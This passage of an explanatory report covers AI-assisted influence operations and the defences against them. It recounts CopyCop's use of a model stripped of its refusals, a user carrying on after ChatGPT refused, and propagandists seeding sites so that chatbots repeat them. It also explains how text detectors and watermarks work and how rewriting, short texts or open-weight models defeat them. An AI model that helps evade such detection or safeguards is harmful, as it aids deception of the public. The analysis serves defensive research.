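The network published many articles with its models' errors still in them. Icard and colleagues found leftover instructions or similar traces on 50 of the 84 French sites, in about 9% of the articles. These counts are approximate because another model did the searching and no person checked its findings. In one article, the model had added a ten-point checklist of how it had followed its instructions, which included condemning President Macron, writing positively about Putin and removing references to other media. In others, French sentences slipped into English, or the text included a claim to 30 years of expertise. The operators also often reused text, even though a model can word every article differently. About 10% of the articles shared more than half their sentences with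 another article, compared with 2.5% in the ordinary press.

On a site called Silver City News, a supposed exclusive about Russian plans for a massive attack on Ukraine ended with a note that the "rewrite" was meant to be clear and concise. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals also makes it worse at following instructions, which would make such slips more common. That may be part of the reason, but DCWeekly's articles had contained similar notes when the site used OpenAI's model. The more likely explanation is that nobody read the article to the end before publishing it, since anyone who had would have seen the note.

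Skipping the check makes sense if hardly anyone is supposed to read the articles closely. Of the 35 American sites, only six had carried the network's own fabrications or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 published only rewritten news. People, probably at the think tank, seem to prepare the fabricated stories, and the machine-written articles make the sites carrying them look believable.

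### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked the model to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and who then became prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement. The six-part draft plan called for spreading negative comments about Takaichi, attacking her position on immigration through complaints from invented foreign residents, and stirring up discontent about the cost of living. It also called for accusing her of far-right sympathies, directing anger at American tariffs, and praising conditions in Inner Mongolia.

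ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped. At the end of the month, the same user asked the model to polish a status report on a campaign against Takaichi that was already under way. The campaign described in the report closely followed the earlier draft but left out Inner Mongolia.

OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag named in the report, Japanese for "right-wing symbiont". They found small numbers of posts using it on X, the art site Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, alongside cartoons about Takaichi's supposed far-right links. In November, a more idiomatic version of the hashtag appeared with the same cartoons. None of this material seemed to come from OpenAI's models, although one Pixiv account had labelled most of its cartoons as AI-generated.

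Almost nobody saw the campaign. By the end of November, the most popular of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had four views, and the most popular Pixiv cartoon had 108. Typical posts on X drew no reaction. Some of the campaign was already gone by then, as the user reported that platforms had removed nearly 200 accounts in the first few days.

The refusal evidently did not stop the campaign. It may have delayed the campaign or made it worse, but the user already had a detailed plan and needed little help. OpenAI's records were more useful than the refusal, since investigators got a hashtag to look for from them. If the user had polished the status report with a model on a local machine, OpenAI would have learned nothing about what happened after the refusal.

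Other reports that the user asked ChatGPT to edit described "cyber special operations" on a much larger scale, with 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere and thousands of fake accounts. According to one, teams had experimented on their own machines with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it is plausible because the material online had to come from somewhere other than ChatGPT. People or another company's hosted model could also have produced that material.

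By the user's own count, one unit made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. The true figure is unlikely to be higher, because someone reporting to superiors has little reason to understate success. The count also does not show whether the shares and comments came from real people.

Some of these operations can do harm even with low engagement because they target individuals, and harassment can work even if only the victim and a platform's moderators see it. The user described spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported in 2023 that such material was circulating. The operators also claimed to have reported Hui Bo's X account thousands of times for invented offences. X had restricted the account, though OpenAI could not establish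 why.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Recorded Future both rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published. It has six categories:

| Category | How far the campaign has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on each of several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
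| 4 | Mainstream media |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or a call for violence |

According to Recorded Future, CopyCop's stories routinely reach categories 3 and 4, and some earlier ones reached category 5. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above category 2.

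The scale records where a story has spread, which investigators can observe. It does not measure how many people saw or believed it. An unread article on a regional news site can therefore rank higher than a post on X with 150,000 views.

### Audiences are harder to get than text

Many people who study these campaigns think that a campaign's reach depends on its access to an audience and hardly at all on how much text it can produce. A case that OpenAI called "Fish Food" supports this view. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six X accounts. One post, on an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, on an account with 827 followers, had 57 views.

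This comparison covers only six posts with different wording, and it was not an experiment. But wording is unlikely to explain a 2,600-fold difference between texts from the same batch, and the accounts' follower counts easily explain it. Because a model wrote all six posts, the comparison cannot show whether human writing would have done better.

The same user asked ChatGPT to help with proposals for covert campaigns in Africa, including a network of local agents and paid articles in the French-language press. The most ambitious proposal had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. Text would be a tiny part of that budget, since $600,000 would buy about 24 million machine-written posts even at the highest of the 2023 prices that Musser used.

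According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people before the 2016 American election and published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak. The campaign reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook without a language model, though researchers still disagree about whether it changed anything. The Chinese unit described to ChatGPT made at least fifty times as many posts as the agency published in a peak week, and hardly any attracted attention.

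Fraudsters can reach victims by buying advertisements. OpenAI banned a network, probably in Cambodia, that ran paid social media advertisements for a fake dating agency, aimed at Indonesian men with an interest in golf, yachts and fine dining. Those who clicked met a chatbot posing as a receptionist, and then human staff, who may not have spoken the men's language well and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. The scammers' own records suggest they had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures.

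Two Chinese campaigns had no comparable access. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one set of accounts that posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for high electricity bills, and another that attacked American tariffs. Most of their posts drew little or no reaction, and OpenAI put the activity in category 1. The company reported that the campaigns had failed to spread even though it had an interest in the subject, since accounts apparently connected to the tariff campaign also falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

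The operators of both campaigns disguised their location to use ChatGPT, although capable Chinese models were free to download. OpenAI does not know why. Either they thought the hosted model was better or they found it more convenient, so withdrawing access would at least have caused them some trouble.

### Articles in real news outlets

Propagandists can sometimes reach a news outlet's audience by getting it to publish a fluent article. OpenAI banned an account, probably Russian, that was used to write long commentaries for African news websites. Many appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no trace of him in Norway's research database, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. The operation's articles did better than its Facebook pages, the largest of which had only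 about 3,000 followers. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of category 4 because real outlets had published the articles.

A campaign in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, received the same rating. Its accounts posted complaints under Rolling Stone Argentina's posts about music, where one reader replied "eh????". Most of its own Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites in Argentina apparently published some of its articles. OpenAI could not find out how the articles had been accepted.

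In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two larger cases. An Iranian operation had offered articles about the war between the United States and Iran under the names of at least seven invented journalists. Johnson reports that about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets around the world published almost 100 of them. OpenAI put the operation in category 4, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions on social media.

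The other case, which OpenAI called "Dark Clark", received a 5. Russian operatives ran a research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented director named Mia Clark. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. During protests in Bolivia, they released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The denial shows that the story had spread far enough to worry the authorities, but not how many people believed it.

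This operation, the highest-rated campaign in OpenAI's reports, relied more on people than on the model for its writing. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who seem to have had no idea that they were working for Russians. The campaign relied heavily on their good faith to look genuine. The operatives used ChatGPT for internal reports and to forge leaked documents.

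Impersonating experts can take less work than this. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts promoting another think tank. Some of the researchers the think tank listed said they had no connection with it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*.

These cases qualify the idea of a bottleneck but do not overturn it. Models make it much cheaper to supply small outlets with articles in good English or Spanish, and an editor who is short of material may accept them, which gives the text some distribution. But most of the outlets that accepted such articles were small, and editors can easily guard against them. An editor who had asked Manuel Godsin for a video call or looked up his doctorate would probably have exposed him before his first article appeared.

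State propagandists also use models for work that readers never see. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian propagandists had Claude draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. DiResta considers it an open question whether such campaigns change public opinion. Bond (2026) reported in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* that, shortly before the November 2026 American midterms, researchers saw Kremlin-backed groups return to tactics from earlier elections.

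### Writing for search engines and chatbots

A site that no person visits may still influence people if a search engine or a chatbot uses it. A chatbot with web search retrieves pages that seem relevant to a question and bases its answer partly on them. A few hundred propaganda pages will make little difference on a subject that reputable outlets have covered thoroughly. They can have more influence when the subject is an invented scandal, because the only pages about it may be by the people who invented it. If ten of their sites repeat the story, a chatbot may treat them as ten separate sources.

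Publishing in volume would then be useful again, even if no people read the text. Dougan has said publicly that he wants to influence chatbots in this way, and Recorded Future thinks CopyCop could make its stories look well confirmed by repeating them across many sites. Developers may also collect the pages as training data for future models. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) reports that chatbots occasionally link to websites and posts from foreign information operations.

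The tactic therefore works at least some of the time. It is much less clear how often ordinary users receive such links, or whether the links affect what they believe. Recorded Future advises search and AI companies to keep known propaganda sites out of their results. Many of these sites can be identified by their shared servers and registrations, but CopyCop added more than 300 in under nine months, so any list of them soon goes out of date.

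## How machine-written text is detected, and how often detectors are wrong

Software can now recognise most of the machine-written text that ordinary readers miss. In tests on English passages of a few hundred words, the best commercial detector wrongly flagged fewer than one human-written text in a thousand and caught nearly everything models wrote from plain prompts. Detectors do worse on very short texts, edited texts, close imitations of a particular author and some languages other than English. Some developers also add a hidden statistical mark, called a watermark, to their models' output, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out.

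### How predictable the text is

One kind of detector uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. The model reads the text from the beginning and, at each point, computes the probability of the token that actually comes next. Machine-written text usually gets higher probabilities, because models mostly draw likely tokens, while people more often choose words that a model would not expect. The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity:

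perplexity = P(x₁ … xₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In the library letter, "open at nine" had a probability of 9%, which gives a perplexity of 0.09^(−1/3), or about 2.2. If "at" has a probability of 60% after "close", and "teatime" has a probability of 0.1% after "close at", then "close at teatime" has a perplexity of about 22.

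*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than six million machine-written texts, reports average perplexities measured with a small Llama model. Human texts averaged 9.1, GPT-4's 5.0 and ChatGPT's 3.4. But texts by MPT, an older open-weight model, averaged 14.0, so a detector that relied only on low perplexity would classify them as human.

Low perplexity can also lead detectors to mistake human writing for machine-written text. People writing in a second language often rely on common words and set phrases, which are easy for a model to predict. Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 exam essays by non-native speakers of English. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and only two essays went unflagged. Schnell cautions that the result may not apply to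 current detectors.

### Classifiers trained on examples

A classifier learns from thousands of texts that its developers labelled as human-written or machine-written. It can pick up patterns that nobody has described, but it may fail on kinds of text that were missing from its training data.

OpenAI tested two classifiers for detecting GPT-2's output. The simpler one counted words and pairs of neighbouring words. According to Solaiman and colleagues, it was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% of the time on text from the largest, where guessing would have scored 50%. The other was RoBERTa, a language model designed for analysing text, which OpenAI fine-tuned to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. It caught about 95% of the largest version's text, but did worse on short passages and on text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. OpenAI judged 95%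 too low to rely on the detector alone, and recommended combining it with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as when and where someone posted the text.

OpenAI also expected detection to become harder as models grew. That was true of its own detector. Dugan and colleagues set each of 12 detectors to flag 5% of human texts wrongly, and then measured how much machine text it caught. These are the results for four of them:

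| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 (chat version) | All 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's larger RoBERTa classifier | 96.3% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| GPTZero | 38.8% | 99.4% | 97.1% | 98.5% | 66.5% |
| Originality.ai | 99.1% | 98.2% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 85.0% |
| Binoculars | 68.9% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 97.6% | 79.6% |

GPTZero and Originality.ai are commercial products, while Binoculars is free and compares the predictions of two language models. All three detected chatbot text far better than OpenAI's old classifier did, and text from the chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model, was no harder for them to detect than text from GPT-4. The lower averages in the last column come from models whose writing differs from that of the popular chatbots. Changing the settings for sampling tokens shifted accuracy by up to 38 points.

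A detector returns a score, and its user must choose the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. A poor choice can make a usable detector useless. In *RAID*'s figures, which *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces, a free detector called GLTR flags 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at a threshold of 0.95. Another detector, Binoculars, flags none at either threshold. The same score can therefore mean different things on different detectors, and a result of "98% AI" does not mean a 98% chance that a machine wrote the text.

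### Tests on newer models

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews and novels. They had four models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a counterpart to each passage. With the threshold at 0.5, the error rates were as follows, and the ranges show the differences between the four models:

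| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3 to 2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7 to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3 to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2's text | 95% | 0.5 to 1.8% |

Pangram made no errors in 1,992 passages, but its actual false positive rate on such text could still be as high as about 0.15%. The result for RoBERTa is hard to reconcile with *Who Writes What*, where a RoBERTa detector also trained on GPT-2's text flagged only 6.6% of human texts at the same threshold. Such a large gap suggests that the detector was run differently or its scores were misread in one of the tests. In either case, a detector trained on GPT-2's text is not a reliable way to tell whether a machine wrote a letter today.

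Passages of under 50 words, about the length of a social media post, were harder to classify. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of those written by humans, depending on the genre. Of only about nine news snippets by Claude Opus 4, Pangram missed 22% and GPTZero missed 44%. Originality.ai gave no score for some short passages.

In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the three commercial detectors on text from newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages of about 500 words, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. When the models wrote from a prompt of a few words, Pangram missed none of their 297 passages, GPTZero missed two and Originality.ai missed one. When the models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10%, 11% and 18% of passages. In scientific writing, each missed about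 a quarter or more.

### Asking a language model

In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Many people mocked Granta, the magazine that had published the story, for asking Claude whether a machine had written it. The author was later cleared of misconduct. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, argue that Granta tried this method only a few months too early.

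One study collected tens of thousands of documents from 24 public datasets and used models to identify who had written each one. Gemini 4 Carbon and the latest version of Pangram each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none as machine-written and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, though the study found that general-purpose models could match Pangram. The results may slightly overstate accuracy on news published today. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, but nobody knows for certain who wrote them.

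Language models also cost less to use as detectors than Pangram does. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol checked 1,000 documents, averaging about 750 words each, for $27, compared with $376 for Pangram. At Pangram's price of five cents per 100 words, checking 10,000 letters of 300 words each would cost $1,500, while generating them would cost about $40 at the illustrative price used earlier. A regulator could save money by checking only a sample.

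An investigator may also want to know which model wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the eight other developers in the test, no model identified the right one more than 35% of the time. Models usually mistook text by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Claude's, and text by Alibaba's Qwen models for GPT's. Such a mistake could lead investigators to ask a company for account records that do not exist.

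### Edited text and other languages

Most of these tests compare text written entirely by people with text written entirely by machines. Much real text is a mixture, and researchers disagree about how a detector should label it. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested abstracts of scientific papers that models had rewritten. The share that Pangram labelled fully human ranged from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, and the study counted these as misses. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested human abstracts that models had only lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of them and GPTZero 38 to 49%, and this study counted the flags as mistakes.

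Pangram flagged between 55 and 80% of the abstracts across the two studies. One group of researchers concluded that it missed too much, and the other that it flagged too many people's work. Both conclusions are reasonable, because a journal that bans AI needs to flag text that a journal permitting AI help with grammar would accept. Rewriting machine-written text, by hand or with software, generally makes detectors less accurate.

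Some detectors offer a "mixed" verdict, and institutions should be careful with it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram very rarely gave an "AI" verdict on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI and also accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold.

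Desai and colleagues' near-zero false positive rates apply only to English, since they excluded other languages from the calculation. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh. One publicly downloadable detector flagged 81.4% of human passages as machine-written and generally gave human text higher scores than machine text, so reversing its results would have improved it. CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites, publishes in several languages besides English, so investigators cannot assume that a detector that works well in English will work on everything such a network publishes.

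### When machine text is rare

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the texts it flags. Suppose a newspaper receives 10,000 letters, of which 1% are machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It flags 95 of the 100 machine-written letters. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 human letters, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are correct. In general,

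share of flags that are correct = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of texts that are machine-written, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate. With error rates from the tests above, the same 10,000 letters would give these results:

| Detector and test | Machine letters flagged | Human letters flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time on both kinds | 95 | 495 | 16% |
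| Originality.ai, imitated styles (Epoch AI) | 82 | 380 | 18% |
| GPTZero, ordinary machine text (Jabarian and Imas) | 99 | 70 | 58% |
| Pangram, rewritten health abstracts | 55 | 2 | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Desai and colleagues) | 97 | 1 | 99% |

Each test used different texts, so the rows can't be used to rank the detectors. But when humans wrote nearly all the letters, the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the false positive rate. Pangram missed almost half the machine text in the rewritten abstracts, yet at its measured false positive rate, hardly any of its flags would be wrong. That rate is based on a single error in 5,000 abstracts, and the true rate could be as high as 0.11%. Pangram would then flag 11 human-written letters instead of two, and 83% of its flags would be correct.

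The proportion of machine text matters just as much. If half the letters were machine-written, even the detector with 95% accuracy would be right about 95% of the letters it flagged. An agency that has received 20,000 suspiciously similar emails can therefore rely on a mediocre detector more than an editor checking ordinary letters can. But the editor usually cannot know the proportion in advance.

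### A limit on every detector

No detector can separate human from machine writing if the two are the same. Sadasivan and colleagues showed in 2023 how its accuracy depends on the difference between them:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the area under a curve described below, is the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one no better than chance has 0.5. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two kinds of writing differ. It is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a person's text falls in the set and the probability that a model's does. TV is 0 when people and the model write every text equally often, and 1 when they never write the same text.

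The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed its false positive rate, f, by at most TV. Plotting the share caught against f for every possible threshold gives a curve that cannot rise above f + TV, or above 1. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is therefore at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. A TV of 0.2 limits the AUROC to 0.68, a TV of 0.5 to 0.875, and a TV of 0.9 to 0.995.

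The same reasoning shows how far current models are from the limit. If a detector catches 97% of machine texts and flags almost no human ones, TV must be at least about 0.97 for the texts in that test, which puts the bound on AUROC above 0.999. Training models to be helpful seems to give their writing recognisable patterns, since Dugan and colleagues found chat versions easier to detect than the base models they were built from. The bound would start to matter if models imitated human writing much more closely.

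It also applies to one text at a time, and detection can be far more accurate with many texts from one source. A poor detector might flag 60% of machine texts and 40% of human ones. Over 100 texts, a machine account would get about 60 flags and a human account about 40. Classifying every account with more than 50 flags as a machine would be wrong only about 2 or 3% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they often are not. If a person's plain style misleads a detector once, it will probably do so every time, so testing more of their texts would only make the wrong verdict look more certain. Using several detectors doesn't necessarily help either, since all seven detectors flagged the same 18 exam essays.

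### Watermarks

A developer can also deliberately make its model's text easier to detect by adding a watermark, a pattern in the model's choice of words that readers don't notice but that anyone with a secret key can test for. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, introduced a method that Adobe describes as one of the foundational ones. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list in a way that looks random. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens so that the model picks them more often.

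Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If the green list always contains a share γ of the vocabulary, a text of T tokens without the watermark will contain about γT green ones. For a text with G green tokens,

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

shows how many standard deviations the count lies above that average. With T = 200, γ = 0.5 and G = 140, z is 40 divided by 7.07, or about 5.7. Only about one unmarked text in 130 million would score that high by luck.

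The test is less reliable on short posts. A 40-token post with the same 70% of green tokens has a z of only 2.5, and about 83 in every 10,000 unmarked posts of that length would score at least that high by chance and look watermarked.

Green lists change the model's probabilities, which can affect its writing. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, changes only the source of the randomness. In a simplified version, the program draws two candidate tokens from the model's usual probabilities. The key and the preceding words assign every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1, as if by coin toss. The program picks the candidate with a 1 over the one with a 0, or picks at random if they tie. Averaged over all possible keys, each token comes up exactly as often as it would without the watermark, but more of the chosen tokens have a 1.

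For the next word of the library letter, the two draws differ about 66% of the time. When they differ, the winner has a 1 in 75% of cases instead of 50%, so about 67% of the chosen words overall would have a 1. When only one token fits, such as "clock" after "nine o'", both candidates are the same and the key makes no difference. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker watermark than open-ended prose.

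According to CEPA, a think tank, Google tested its SynthID-Text watermark on almost 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, and users rated the watermarked responses as highly as the unwatermarked ones. Anthropic now uses a version of the method in its current models and many older ones. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the mark contains no information about the user, survives light editing and disappears if someone replaces every word.

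People who receive a text cannot easily check it for these watermarks yet. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says its detector is in a private preview, mainly for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Other developers have their own keys, so a newspaper would have to run a separate check for each company. Finding no watermark proves little, because the text may come from a model that doesn't add one, or it may come from Claude but be too short or too heavily edited for the watermark to be detected.

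### Why open-weight models can go without

A model's weights only produce probabilities for the next token. A separate program uses them to choose each token, and both kinds of watermark are added in that program. The provider of a hosted model runs the program and can watermark all of the model's output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, including a propagandist, can use a program that adds no watermark.

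Developers could instead try to train the pattern into the weights. The first draft of the European code on marking AI content suggested this for open-weight models, according to *EU AI Act* (2025) by the law firm Cooley. The mark would survive if users ran the model in different software, and would probably remain in the text of those who never tried to remove it. But anyone who has the weights can change them. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) found that no current method met all four of the EU's criteria, which include reliability and robustness. It recommended more research on watermarks inside the model.

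### The European duty to mark text

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, so the requirement now covers them too. Signing the code is voluntary, but the law applies to providers either way.

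Under the final code, providers must watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens (about 150 words), according to the law firm Freshfields. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting, said watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. The rule covers a 300-word letter to a newspaper but not a typical social media post. The threshold makes technical sense because a watermark in so few words would be unreliable, but it exempts the kind of text that many influence operations produce most.

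About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, the Chinese developers of several leading open-weight models. Not every signatory began watermarking its text immediately. In August, OpenAI's watermarking still focused mainly on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

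The law also requires organisations that use AI to label machine-written text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has been reviewed by a human and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it, as IRIS's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains. The exemption seems reasonable for a newspaper whose reporters use AI to tidy their drafts. Covert operators will not label their text, so the law will mostly help identify output from people who use a mainstream hosted model and don't disguise it.

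### Signals outside the text

Platforms, providers and agencies can also check how a text was submitted. They may know when someone opened the account, when it posts, and whether it shares an internet address, phone number or email provider with other accounts. These signals work equally well for human and machine writing, and they don't become less reliable when models write better. Recorded Future used such signals to link CopyCop's sites without having to assess their text.

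Several signals together can be conclusive even when no single one is. A simple way to combine them is to use Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds that a text belongs to a campaign by how much more common each signal is in campaigns than elsewhere. In an invented example where one letter in 100 comes from a campaign that uses only machine-written text, the odds start at 1 to 99.

| Evidence | How much more common in the campaign | Probability that the letter belongs to it |
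|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% |
| Flag from a detector with 95% accuracy | 19 times | 16% |
| The account is less than a week old | 10 times | 66% |
| It shares an internet address with 30 other senders | 20 times | 97% |

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent among innocent people too. If a teacher asks a class to write to the council about library hours, thirty pupils might open new accounts on the same afternoon, use the school's internet connection and get help from the same chatbot. They would set off all three signals, and the calculation would wrongly classify them as almost certainly a campaign. Genuine supporters also post at the same time when news breaks, and mobile networks often give many customers the same IP address.

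Platforms and agencies can see more of these signals than editors and outside researchers can. A platform can compare millions of accounts, and an agency can see the internet addresses that comments came from, as when a government website apparently blocked Weiss's laptop. An editor who receives a letter can check only the text and the name. Outside researchers can usually see public information, such as posting times, but not login records.

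### Machine writing and deception

A detector can at best show that a machine produced the words, not who asked for them, whether the sender agrees with them, or whether they are true. CEPA cites an estimate that about four people have learned English as an additional language for every native speaker. Many of these learners use AI to correct or translate what they write. If a pensioner dictates a letter in Polish and has Claude translate it, the whole translation carries Claude's watermark because the model chose every English word, even though the opinion is the pensioner's.

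Deceptive text can also be written entirely by people, as were the Internet Research Agency's posts and much of what the Russian-run Social Research Center published. A perfect detector would have flagged none of this text. If investigators identified campaigns by machine authorship, they would miss operations like these and accuse many honest people who used a language model to help them write.

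Detection is most useful for deciding what to investigate. A sudden rise in machine-written letters on one subject gives an agency good reason to contact some of the senders. Analysis of the wording could not have revealed the denials at South Coast, which came from asking the supposed senders.

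## The staged release of GPT-2 and the copies that followed

Detectors work on text that someone has already produced, but a developer can act earlier by deciding who gets the model. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with a staged release of GPT-2, publishing the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November. Nobody else published a comparable model for about six months. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse during the staged release, but that could mean either that the approach worked or that the danger was small.

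| 2019 | OpenAI publishes | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | A team in Seattle publishes the code and smaller versions of Grover, a model that writes news |
| June | | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announces a copy of the largest version, then decides not to publish it |
| August | 774 million | Students at Brown University publish OpenGPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the 22nd |
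| September | | Salesforce publishes CTRL, with 1.6 billion, and the Grover team publishes its largest model |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | |

### Four decisions

OpenAI's staff had grown worried while trying out GPT-2. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, which draws on interviews, quotes a senior member of the company who generated false stories about Brexit on a laptop at an airport and was startled by how good they were. Others had urged the company not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. In January 2019, Google researchers listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar model. OpenAI wanted to speak first so that it could influence how people discussed the technology.

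In its February announcement, OpenAI said it feared misleading news, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam. It had little evidence about any of them. Clark (2024), the former head of OpenAI's policy team, later conceded in *Import AI 375* that the company had not run enough experiments. Nobody had tested impersonation, for example. OpenAI published a paper and the smallest version, but withheld the training data, the training code and the larger models. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its results, but expected the delay to limit how many would do so at first. It also said it was not sure the decision was right.

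By May, OpenAI had to decide whether to release the 355-million-parameter version. It considered how easily people could get coherent text from each version, how much human help the model needed, and how soon others might publish something similar. It concluded that this version was riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and that many groups could already train an equivalent model. OpenAI also published about 250,000 sample texts for each version and sampling setting, including the versions it was withholding, so that outsiders could work on detecting generated text.

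Most of the findings in August were reasons for caution. Readers had found GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones. OpenAI thought a useful detector would have to be at least 99.9% accurate, and its own detectors fell far short of that. But the company had seen little misuse and many good uses, such as correcting grammar and completing computer code, and more than five groups had told it that they had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version and said that misuse of it, or a partner's findings, could still change the plan for the largest version, but did not say how much misuse that would take.

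In November, OpenAI released the largest version. Readers rated its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then, other developers had published larger models. OpenAI said it had still kept to its original schedule to give the field a complete test case, but the senior member told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

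In both May and November, one reason for release was what others could already do, and no finding about risk stopped a release. The studies may have affected the timing, but OpenAI also had less and less to protect by withholding the models.

### Partners under contract

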